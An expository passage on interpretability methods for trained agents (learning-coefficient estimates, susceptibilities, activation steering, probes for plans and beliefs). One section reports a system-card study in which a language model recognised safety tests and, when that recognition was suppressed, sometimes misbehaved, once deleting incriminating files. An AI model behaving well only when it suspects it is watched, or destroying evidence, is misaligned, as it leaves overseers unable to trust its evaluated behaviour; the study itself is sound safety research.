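The researchers also estimated the LLC using only levels with cheese in the corner. The corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies have the same regret in those levels, but the estimate often spiked or changed slope when the agent switched from one policy to the other. This is evidence that the LLC can reflect a change that doesn't show in the agent's performance on the tested levels. But these estimates varied much more within and between runs, so a single curve would not be a reliable sign that the policy had changed.

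### Measuring the LLC layer by layer

An LLC for the whole network does not show where a change happened. Elliott and colleagues therefore estimated a separate LLC for each of six components: the three convolutional blocks, the two fully connected layers and the policy layer. The calculation is the same, except that the sampler changes only the parameters in one component and keeps all the others at their checkpoint values:

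estimated LLC of component C = nβ × (average regret when only C varies − regret at the checkpoint)

These values don't add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the tiny network that outputs abx, one solution is a = 2, b = 3. If b stays at 3, any change in a raises the loss quadratically, so the LLC of a is 1/2. The same is true of b if a stays at 2. The two values add up to 1, but the LLC of the whole network is only 1/2, because a change in a can make up for a change in b. A layer's LLC measures how precisely that layer must be set when the rest of the network is held fixed.

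In the blind phase, the last two layers had the highest LLCs. This makes sense because a policy that ignores the image depends little on the layers that process it. When the corner phase began, the LLCs of the convolutional blocks rose steeply and overtook the others. The mouse now had to compare its position with the cheese's, at least well enough to avoid going too far up or left. All six LLCs peaked as the cheese phase began.

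### Measuring how a layer responds to a level

The layer-wise LLC averages over all the training levels. To find which levels a layer matters for, Elliott and colleagues adapted susceptibilities, a tool from earlier work on language models. In physics, a magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a small change in an external field. For the mouse, the corresponding change is to make one level slightly more common in training.

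Let s be a level, which here is just a starting position for the mouse and the cheese. Suppose that a fraction h of episodes that would have used the normal mixture of levels now use s. The regret becomes

G_h(w) = (1 − h)G(w) + hG_s(w)

where G is the ordinary regret and G_s is the regret on level s alone. Let O_C(w) be the increase in ordinary regret over the checkpoint when only component C changes. The susceptibility of C to s is then

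χ_C(s) = (1/nβ) × d/dh E_h[O_C], evaluated at h = 0

where E_h is the average over the posterior for the changed mixture. A positive value means that seeing more of level s would increase the effective complexity of the component. A negative value means that it would decrease it, and a value near zero means that the component hardly responds.

Calculating this does not require training a new agent, or even drawing samples for the new mixture. To leading order, the derivative equals a covariance under the original posterior:

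χ_C(s) = −Cov(O_C, G_s − G)

The researchers reuse the many perturbed networks that the sampler produced for the LLC estimates. They calculate each network's regret on level s, then see how the difference between this and its overall regret varies with O_C. The estimator combines samples in which only C varies with samples in which the whole network varies. Each level has six susceptibilities, one per component.

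The phrase "effective complexity" needs some care because the true LLC of a component depends on the exact shape of the regret at its minimum and generally stays the same when the mixture of levels changes slightly. Elliott and colleagues therefore regard susceptibilities as describing the regret landscape at the scale the sampler explores, not as the rate of change of the true LLC.

### Structure in the blind phase

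The researchers grouped levels by where the mouse starts relative to the cheese: directly above, below, left or right of it, or in one of the four diagonal regions. In the blind phase, susceptibilities stood out for the three groups in which the mouse starts to the right of the cheese, below it, or both. These are exactly the levels in which moving up and left can bring the mouse to the cheese. Susceptibilities for most other levels were close to zero. The convolutional blocks accounted for only 1.2% of the variation, as expected when the policy ignores the image.

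Elliott and colleagues take this as a sign of latent geometric "understanding" that affects the policy only later. The evidence for that is fairly weak. A susceptibility depends on the regret in a level, and small changes to a blind policy affect that regret differently depending on whether the policy can reach the cheese. The two sets of levels could therefore separate even if the network didn't represent the difference between them. The result does show that susceptibilities can distinguish levels that the policy treats identically.

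A few levels with unreachable cheese also stood out, with susceptibilities about four times as large as those of the other such levels. In some, the cheese was just to the right of the corner and the mouse started in the left column. In others, the cheese was just below the corner and the mouse started in the top row. The susceptibilities were probably larger because the blind mouse ends up in the corner, one step from the cheese, so a slight tendency to move right or down would sometimes earn a reward. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these near misses help the agent learn to find the cheese, and tested this by removing the levels from training.

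### How the susceptibilities change

The spread of the susceptibilities, measured as the standard deviation across levels and components, changed greatly over training. The table gives the average spread over ten runs.

| Point in training | Spread of susceptibilities |
|---|---|
| Blind phase | 0.00035 |
| Corner phase | 0.0031 |
| Start of the cheese phase | 0.012 |
| End of the cheese phase | 0.0022 |

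The spread grew about ninefold when the mouse began heading for the corner, then almost fourfold when it began heading for the cheese. By the end of training, the spread had fallen to about a fifth of its peak, below its level in the corner phase. The values are small because they are covariances between small changes in regret, so the ratios matter more than the values.

The pattern changed as well as the scale. In the corner phase, the same three groups of levels dominated, but most of the variation now came from the convolutional blocks. At the start of the cheese phase, the other five groups suddenly formed a second cluster with large positive susceptibilities. Susceptibilities for the levels that the corner-seeking policy had already solved stayed near zero or negative.

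By this point, the mouse took a near-optimal path in every level, so its behaviour no longer favoured the levels it had learned first. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network used something like two subroutines, a simple one left over from the corner phase and a more complex one for the new levels. Some of the network's weights may matter much more for some inputs than for others, although a neural network doesn't literally branch between subroutines.

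To check that the clusters reflected a real difference, the researchers randomly perturbed the network and measured regret separately for levels in which the mouse started directly above, below, left or right of the cheese. Early in the cheese phase, the directions with the lowest susceptibilities also tended to have the lowest regret after perturbation. The average rank correlation was 0.87 over 30 runs. The two measurements used separate samples but the same sampling method, so errors in that method could affect both. The results support the claim that the network's performance is more robust in some directions than in others, but not the more specific claim that the network contains two subroutines.

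### Simplification while behaviour stays the same

After the mouse has learned to find the cheese, the network keeps changing even though the policy hardly changes. With α = 0.6, the LLC estimate fell during the cheese phase in 29 of 30 runs, and in the median run it ended at 36% of its initial value. The two clusters of levels also moved closer together.

Testing the agent's behaviour would not reveal any of this. Elliott and colleagues conclude that training continues to simplify how the network represents a fixed policy, perhaps by removing the difference between levels learned early and those learned late. This would fit the mathematical argument that noise moves a network towards solutions with lower LLCs when the loss no longer changes.

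Other measurements only partly support the idea. If the network becomes simpler, one might expect the regret landscape around it to become less curved. The researchers estimated the Hessian trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions. The trace fell in only 19 of the 30 runs, and it did not fall significantly more in runs where the LLC fell more.

Within individual runs, the LLC and the distance between the clusters were strongly correlated (0.95). This is weak evidence of a link between them, because any two quantities that decline steadily over time will be correlated. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit at least three accounts: the subroutines may become equally complex, the network may reorganise without becoming simpler, or all the measures may decline in proportion. A network could also become harder to disrupt just because the gap between its preferred action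 and the alternatives widens. The evidence establishes only that perturbations of the same size do less damage late in the phase than early in it.

### Identical training, different internal structure

In the runs described so far, the cheese was often in the top left corner, so it's not surprising that the network treated some directions differently. Elliott and colleagues also trained 101 agents with the cheese always in a random cell (α = 1). These agents skip the blind and corner phases and learn to find the cheese directly. Rotating the grid by 90 degrees leaves their training problem unchanged, so no direction has a special role.

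Even so, after 2,000 training steps, one or two of the four directions from the cheese to the mouse's starting position had a special role in 79.2% of the networks. A direction counted as special if 99% of the levels in which the mouse started in that direction had lower susceptibilities than 99% of the levels in which it started diagonally from the cheese. The researchers used the second fully connected layer for this comparison.

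The choice varied from run to run. About 57% of the networks singled out one direction and 22% singled out two. In all but one of the networks that singled out two, the directions were at right angles, such as up and left, rather than opposite. Left and up were somewhat more common than right and down, but every direction appeared often.

Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. A symmetric problem can have many equally good solutions that are not symmetric, and settling on one of them breaks the symmetry. Here, the network's random starting values mostly determined the choice. When the researchers retrained agents from the same starting values but with different random episodes, the agents singled out the same direction each time. The researchers don't expect this to hold generally, because each update in their experiments averaged over so many episodes that chance events during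 training had little effect.

The asymmetry in the susceptibilities was mostly temporary. By the end of training, the same test found a special direction in only 2 of 97 networks. Someone who examined only the finished agents would probably have concluded that they treated all directions alike. For safety, the variation between runs matters more than which direction is special in this game. Two agents can have the same training levels and the same near-optimal behaviour but different internal structure, so findings from inspecting one may not apply to the other.

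### What a curve over checkpoints cannot show

Even a reliable curve doesn't show whether the network uses the structure it reveals. A cluster of susceptibilities describes how regret responds to changes in the parameters, but doesn't identify the information that passes through the network when the mouse chooses a move. Elliott and colleagues therefore also changed the agent's activations directly, and the results only partly matched the susceptibilities.

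Curves are also weak evidence about causes. In 104 runs with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, 79 agents went through the corner phase and 25 skipped it. At the end of training, levels in which the mouse started below and to the right of the cheese stood out more in the agents that had gone through the corner phase (p = 0.00016). The difference looked like a lasting trace of the policy these agents had learned during that phase.

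But agents that spent time in the corner phase also reached the cheese phase later, so they had less time to simplify. When the researchers compared agents 6,000 steps after each had entered the cheese phase, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.15), though a weak correlation with time spent in the corner phase remained. Most of the apparent trace was therefore due to timing. The researchers could discover this only because they had many runs with different histories.

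Hitchcock and colleagues faced the same problem outside reinforcement learning. They trained a transformer to simulate colliding grains and found that one susceptibility changed sign at about the time the model became able to handle collisions. That match in time does not establish a causal link.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids of filled and empty cells in which the filled cells had to form an unbroken connection from bottom to top. They predicted from the susceptibilities that sparsely filled grids would make this rule easier to learn. They then retrained the model on data with a larger share of either sparse or dense grids, and it learned the rule faster from the sparse ones. Retraining on altered data is much stronger evidence than a curve measured across checkpoints, because it changes the supposed cause.

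### Sensitivity to the estimator

LLC estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports estimates for a single trained model, with only these settings varied. The estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint. If one study reports an LLC of 300 and another reports 100, the difference may therefore come only from their sampler settings.

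Elliott and colleagues used the same settings at every checkpoint, but this doesn't entirely remove the problem. According to *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026), the size of the region around the checkpoint determines the scale that the estimate measures. A curve from a single setting can be a useful diagnostic, but establishing which features persist across scales requires comparing several settings. Elliott and colleagues did not systematically test whether their clusters persist across settings.

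*From Global to Local* (2025) compares samplers on the attention heads of a language model and finds that ordinary SGLD can produce plausible but wrong LLC estimates without obvious warning signs. The adaptive version, which the gridworld studies used, gave more consistent curves. When its steps were too large, it returned no estimate, which is an easier error to notice.

The clusters also depend on the levels used for the estimate, so they do not describe the network alone. For agents trained with α = 0.6 or 0.5, the clusters from the start of the cheese phase did not appear consistently when Elliott and colleagues evaluated them on uniformly random levels instead of their training mixture.

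Scale is the other major limitation. With only 14,520 levels, the researchers could measure the susceptibility to each one and calculate regret exactly, but the sampling still took around 9,000 GPU-hours, three times as many as training all the agents. Researchers have estimated susceptibilities for language models with more than a billion parameters, where each sample needs little more than one pass through the network. For an agent in a larger environment, estimating regret requires many episodes per sample, so the method will probably need a substitute for regret that takes less computation.

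## Changing an agent's activations to test what it uses

Researchers can test what information an agent's network uses to pick a move by finding a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a concept, changing the activations along that direction, and observing what the agent does. Bush and colleagues used this method to test whether an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban makes plans.

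### From a probe to an intervention

A linear probe gives a score to each possible value of a concept. If g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights for value k, the score is

l_k = w_k · g

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The probe predicts the value with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct value scores highest on labelled examples, and the network itself stays fixed.

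Each w_k is also a direction in the space of activations. Adding α copies of it to g raises the score of value k:

w_k · (g + αw_k) = l_k + α|w_k|²

For example, suppose g = (1, 3), the weights for "left" are (2, 0) and the weights for "right" are (0, 1). The scores are 2 and 3, so the probe predicts "right". Adding the "left" weights changes the activations to (3, 3) and the scores to 6 and 3, so the probe now predicts "left".

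That change is arithmetic, and it would happen even if the agent ignored both activations. The test is to run the rest of the network on the altered activations and see what the agent does. If the agent now goes left, its behaviour depends on something that the added vector changed. This kind of intervention is called activation steering.

### What the Sokoban agent represents

Bush and colleagues used a version of Sokoban in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. It sees the whole board. Its network has three recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next, and each layer has 32 activations for every square. The network updates these activations three times before each move. The agent trained for 250 million moves and has no explicit model of the game.

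The researchers guessed that if this agent plans, it stores its plans square by square, using two concepts:

- Agent approach direction is whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, by which move.
- Box push direction is whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, which way.

Both have five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a position only after the episode ended. A probe that reads these values from the activations is therefore predicting the agent's future behaviour.

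The main probes took as input only the 32 activations for one square and had 160 weights, too few to do much computation of their own. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation of the square. They also trained both kinds on 3-by-3 patches. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a prediction is right with how many of the true cases the probe finds. Accuracy alone would be misleading because "never" is the right answer for most squares. The table gives the range of F1 scores for the four directions across all three layers.

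| Input to the probe | Agent approach | Box push |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, one square | 0.72–0.84 | 0.80–0.93 |
| Raw observation, one square | 0–0.23 | 0–0.31 |
| Activations, 3-by-3 patch | 0.85–0.87 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Raw observation, 3-by-3 patch | 0.33–0.35 | 0.40–0.42 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because a single square doesn't show where the walls and targets are. The comparison with the larger patches is more informative. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input improved the baseline a lot but improved the probes of the agent much less, so most of the information about a square's future is already in the activations for that square.

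Probes did somewhat worse at predicting the similar concepts of how the agent would leave a square and how a box would arrive on it. This fits the rules of the game, in which the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square.

### Reading the plans

When the probe's predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, often early in an episode. The predictions contain some mistakes, mostly in the agent's own path and less often in the boxes' routes, but these almost always disappear later.

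The arrows also change in ways that look like a search. Paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few updates, the plan had switched to a longer route that worked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during an episode, the plan changed to go around it. The plan adapted less reliably when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, staying the same in two of the five examples they show. The researchers designed these levels to make plans easy to see, so the examples can't establish how often the agent does any of this.

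In a more systematic test, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra updates per episode. Over those updates, the decoded plans became better predictions of what the agent later did.

They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent must enter later. If the agent searches backwards from the far end, longer corridors should require more thinking steps, and they did. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2, but it needed three to solve at least half of those with a corridor of length 14.

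### Forcing the agent to take a longer route

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. Each set consisted of 25 designs and their rotations and reflections.

At every step, the researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to the activations for the square at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had taken the first step of that route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

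For comparison, they repeated the procedure with vectors from untrained probes with random weights, scaled to a similar size. The location of the change is the same and its size is about the same, so any difference must come from the direction of the vectors. The table shows the average success rates over five trained and five random probes.

| Layer | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
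|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. Almost any disturbance to the squares on the short route may sometimes make the agent avoid it. Results also varied greatly between random probes, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for agent routes, so five probes give only a rough baseline. The evidence is strongest for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked, and weakest for box routes in the first layer.

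When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction vectors, success fell for both agent and box routes, but much more for agent routes. The researchers suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by ruling out squares, and plans box routes in some other way.

The researchers also tried to improve the agent's play. They used 200 levels with the blocked-corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without extra thinking time. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed. General disruption is a less natural explanation for this result, because the agent did something difficult that it could not do before. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, the vectors for the agent's step were highly successful, but those for the box did no better than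 random ones.

### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. They trained new probes at each checkpoint because the correct labels change as the agent's behaviour changes. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve only if it had five steps to think.

The agent began to benefit reliably from thinking time only once probes could read its plans well. Thinking time also tended to help the agent solve more levels at the checkpoints where it most improved the decoded plans.

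We would expect this timing if the agent uses the plans to take advantage of extra time. But many abilities improve early in training, and a correlation across checkpoints cannot show which of them is responsible. The steering experiments are better evidence that the plans matter, although the researchers ran them only on the finished agent. Researchers could connect the two results by delaying the development of the plan representations and checking whether the benefit of thinking time also appears later.

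The researchers found similar evidence in a network without recurrent layers and preliminary evidence in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Steering the mouse away from the cheese

In the gridworld, Elliott and colleagues used steering to check a result from susceptibilities. Many agents trained with the cheese in random places had one or two special directions. For example, susceptibilities might be unusually low in levels where the mouse started to the right of the cheese. The researchers reasoned that if the network handled those levels differently, it might also be harder to steer in them.

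They did not use a probe. For each level, they recorded a layer's activations a, moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, and recorded the new activations a_M. They then added part of the difference to the original activations:

a + s(a_M − a)

At s = 0 the layer has its activations from the original level. At s = 1 it has exactly the activations it would have in the mirrored level. Since this network has no memory, the mouse should then go the other way. The researchers looked for the threshold, the smallest s at which moving towards the cheese was no longer the network's top choice. A higher threshold means the agent is harder to steer.

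Of 101 agents, 79 had special directions early in training and gave usable measurements. The table compares the average threshold for the special directions with the average for the other directions.

| Layer | Difference in threshold | Agents in which special directions were harder to steer |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional block | −0.025 | 37% |
| Second convolutional block | +0.009 | 54% |
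| Third convolutional block | +0.073 | 68% |
| First fully connected layer | +0.080 | 72% |
| Second fully connected layer | +0.076 | 76% |

From the third block onwards, the special directions were harder to steer on average, and this was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0000001). But the differences were modest, and even in the best layer about a quarter of agents did not fit the pattern. In the first block, the special directions were easier to steer.

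Elliott and colleagues also tested agents for which the cheese was in the corner in half of the training levels. There the difference was larger, at 0.12 early in the cheese phase and 0.25 at the end of training. However, several results do not fit the idea that steering and susceptibilities measure the same thing:

- In nearly all of these agents, levels with the mouse to the right of the cheese or below it were harder to steer. This was true even when the susceptibilities did not single out those directions, although the difference was then smaller (0.17 compared with 0.25).
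- In the agents that trained with the cheese in random places, the special directions had almost disappeared from the susceptibilities by the end of training. The difference in steering remained. Directions that were special early on predicted which levels would be hard to steer at the end (a difference of 0.127) better than the susceptibilities at the end did (0.024, which is not significant).
- If the difference in steering were left over from the corner phase, agents that had skipped that phase should have had less of it. They had more, 0.193 compared with 0.111 when they entered the cheese phase.

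The researchers conclude that the network's asymmetry has several aspects and that susceptibilities detect only some of them. The network may therefore still be asymmetrical after a pattern disappears from the susceptibilities.

A wider gap between the network's preferred move and the alternatives would also raise the threshold, so a high threshold doesn't necessarily mean that the network uses a separate procedure.

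### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

A successful intervention shows that the altered activations caused the new behaviour. Researchers usually want the stronger conclusion that the network relies on the same mechanism without the intervention. This does not always follow, because the network may never produce the altered activations on its own.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, explain how easily an intervention can move activations outside their natural distribution. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the circle. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues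 examined three common intervention methods in language models, and all three methods moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output is the same. Other departures switch on a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with four activations and three units:

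u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), with totals of 0.25 and 0.5. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), and both have a total of 0. The third unit is never active.

A standard way to steer from B to A is to add the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The total is now 0.5, so the network answers "A", but the entire total comes from the third unit. A researcher who looked only at the answer would think the intervention had used the network's normal way of recognising A.

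One proposed safeguard is to move the altered activations to the nearest point between natural ones. In this example, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a total of 0, so the effect disappears. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the effect was unnatural. But the same correction also cancels the intervention on the other B input, which had worked through the first unit, and class A does use that unit. A point between natural activations is not necessarily natural, so an effect that disappears after this correction may still have been genuine.

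This caution also applies to the gridworld test, because its thresholds come from points between the two endpoints. The endpoints themselves are natural, which is an advantage over adding an arbitrary vector.

### Dormant pathways

A related problem arises when researchers search for the direction that most effectively changes the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a network that returns its input unchanged. From an input x, the network computes three activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output, because h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

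Suppose we run the network on x = 1, but replace the activations' component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with its value for x = 3. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 + 1 = 3, which is the answer for x = 3. The intervention produces this answer without changing the third activation, which normally carries x to the output. Instead, it uses the difference in the first activation between the two inputs to change the second activation, which affects the output.

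Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, and measured how much replacing it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

Changing the activations along one direction in a middle layer reduced the preference by 46.7%, but replacing all of that layer's activations made the preference slightly stronger (a reduction of −8%). When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights multiply by zero, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. That part cannot affect the model on its own, so removing it should have made little difference if the direction really carried the information. For another direction,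 in the main stream of activations that runs through the model, the same control changed the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this distinction depends on the choice of coordinates in their three-activation network, because rotating the activations can make the misleading direction the one that carries the information. In GPT-2 Small, they rely on independent evidence about which components do the task.

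The Sokoban study is less exposed to this problem because Bush and colleagues trained their probes to predict the agent's behaviour, not to change it. A direction along which the activations hardly vary is of little use for prediction, so training should give it little weight in a probe. It is also hard to attribute the agent's response to an unrelated pathway, because in the paper's examples the decoded plan followed the long route well beyond the one square the researchers had marked.

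The added vectors may still have produced unnatural activations. When the researchers made the vectors much larger, success rates fell, which they attribute to activations leaving their usual range. A more direct check would be to measure how far the activations moved at the strength used in the main experiment. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting that distance, looking for units that become active only under the intervention, and repeating the intervention in different contexts, because a change that looks harmless in one context may alter behaviour in another.

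Grant and colleagues also trained interventions to stay close to natural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the distance from natural activations without making the intervention less accurate. In a small artificial task, interventions that stayed closer also worked better on classes outside their training data. But an intervention that stays close can still activate a hidden pathway, and they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

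### Comparing a frontier model before and after post-training

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) applies these methods to a much larger system, a language model, and combines steering with a comparison of checkpoints. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests.

The researchers compared the final model with an early checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They described the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called features, and each is labeled according to the text that activates it.

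Several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had increased most on tests of misconduct. The researchers selected four for further study, labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The features' activation had hardly changed on ordinary documents.

They then suppressed these features by steering in the opposite direction while the model worked through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. They did the same with six other features and with four directions derived from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one saying that a scenario is fictional and another saying that it is real. Without steering, the model said it might be in a test in more than 80% of the scenarios, and it never misbehaved.

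Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. In one scenario, the model deleted incriminating files that it had previously refused to delete. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features with vectors of the same size. This reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misconduct, so a disturbance of that size alone doesn't explain the results. Even with the features suppressed, the model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios.

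It is less clear what the suppressed features represent. The "fake or suspicious content" feature also makes the model more likely to produce the word "fraud", so suppressing it might weaken the model's recognition of wrongdoing as well as of a test. In one example, the model still recognised the wrongdoing, writing that using certain data would violate policy, but used the data anyway. The researchers also chose the steering strength by hand to maximise the effect while keeping the text coherent, which makes the size of the effect hard to interpret.

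To see whether the features matter without steering, Anthropic sampled ten responses to each scenario from the early checkpoint. It used this checkpoint because the final model mentioned testing so often that too few other responses were left for a reliable analysis. Among the early checkpoint's responses that did not mention testing, the activations of the four features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. Activations from the prompts alone predicted it even less well. The researchers conclude that the features explain a small part of the variation in behaviour.

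The company thinks the increase in these features probably caused part of the improvement in test behaviour during post-training. The evidence is indirect. Suppressing a feature in the final model shows that the model's behaviour depends on it, but the early checkpoint differs from the final one in many other ways. A closer test would set the features in the final model to their earlier levels and measure how much of the improvement disappears.

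The researchers point out that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, so the results also do not imply that it behaved well in order to pass. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. It also reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier ones, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

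## Measuring what an agent knows when it sees only part of its environment

The gridworld mouse and the Sokoban agent both saw their whole board, so their mistakes did not come from missing information about the current position. Many agents see only part of their environment. A delivery robot sees only the street it is in, and a card player sees only one hand. To find out what such an agent has learned, researchers need to compare what its network represents with both the truth and what the agent could have worked out from what it has seen.

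### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in a state s that the agent does not see. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives a reward and an observation o′, which has probability O(o′ | s′). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

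The agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far. Its belief state b(s) is the probability of each hidden state given that history. Suppose the agent has belief b and takes action a. Before it looks again, the probability that the environment is now in s′ is the sum over all the states it could have come from:

predicted b(s′) = Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The agent then observes o′. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each predicted probability by the probability of seeing o′ in that state, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

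b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Σ_x O(o′ | x) Σ_s T(x | s, a) b(s)

The belief update uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. The best return an agent can expect also depends on its history only through the belief, so an ideal agent could discard everything else and still choose well.

A recurrent network similarly computes its new memory from its old memory and its latest input. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) give this similarity as a reason to look for beliefs in such networks, even when nobody has trained them to compute beliefs.

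### Why a perfect reasoner can fail a probe

In the earlier two-door example, suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right and the mouse has a sensor that is right 85% of the time. If the sensor points left, the belief in "left" is

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

If a second, independent signal also points left, the belief rises to

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

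If the second signal points right instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

The cheese doesn't move in this example, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. If the cheese switched doors 10% of the time between signals, the belief of 0.85 would first fall to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. A second signal pointing left would then raise it only to about 0.95.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the cheese's true location from the network's activations. After one signal, the probe cannot be right more than 85% of the time on new episodes. The agent has no other information about the cheese, so a score of 85% is compatible with perfect reasoning.

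Accuracy can also miss an improvement in the belief. Two signals agree 74.5% of the time, and the best guess is right 97% of the time when they agree and half the time when they disagree. Overall accuracy is still 85%, but the agent now knows when it is likely to be right, so its average surprise (the negative log-probability it gives to the true location) falls from 0.42 to 0.28 nats.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using an ideal observer's belief as the standard. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a probe of a language model correctly identified the current value of a hidden variable with eight possible values 57.7% of the time. An ideal observer of the same text would be correct 76.2% of the time, so the probe achieved about three quarters of the possible accuracy. The probe also explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's belief (an R² of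 0.49). In a control model, the R² was low, but the probe still identified the hidden value more often than chance. Finding information about the true state in a network is therefore not enough to show that the network tracks the ideal belief.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) shows how the choice of standard matters for acting agents. It asks agents about their environment and scores each answer positively if it matches the true state and negatively if it doesn't. This is a reasonable way to find agents that ignore what they have just observed, but a mouse that trusts a misleading signal would also get a negative score, even though its belief is the right one given what it has observed.

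Researchers usually look for beliefs with linear probes. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) explains that linear probes are suitable because predictions about the next observation are linear in the belief. If b is the mouse's belief in "left", the probability that the next signal points left is 0.85b + 0.15(1 − b), or 0.15 + 0.7b. But this prediction is b rescaled and shifted, so a linear probe could also recover b from a network that stored only the prediction. The probe therefore could not tell which of the two the network represents.

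### Belief information in agents that learn from reward

Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks by Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the return from each action. In one environment, a T-shaped maze, the agent sees a cue at the start indicating whether the treasure is up or down at the far end of a corridor. It has to remember the cue until it gets there.

During training, the researchers repeatedly estimated how many bits of information the network's memory contained about the ideal belief, a quantity called mutual information. They compared five types of recurrent network, training each four times. Mutual information and return both rose during training, and the two were correlated in every environment.

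| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, corridor of length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, corridor of length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, length 50, some moves random | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain walk, only noisy altitude observed | 0.59 | 0.30 |
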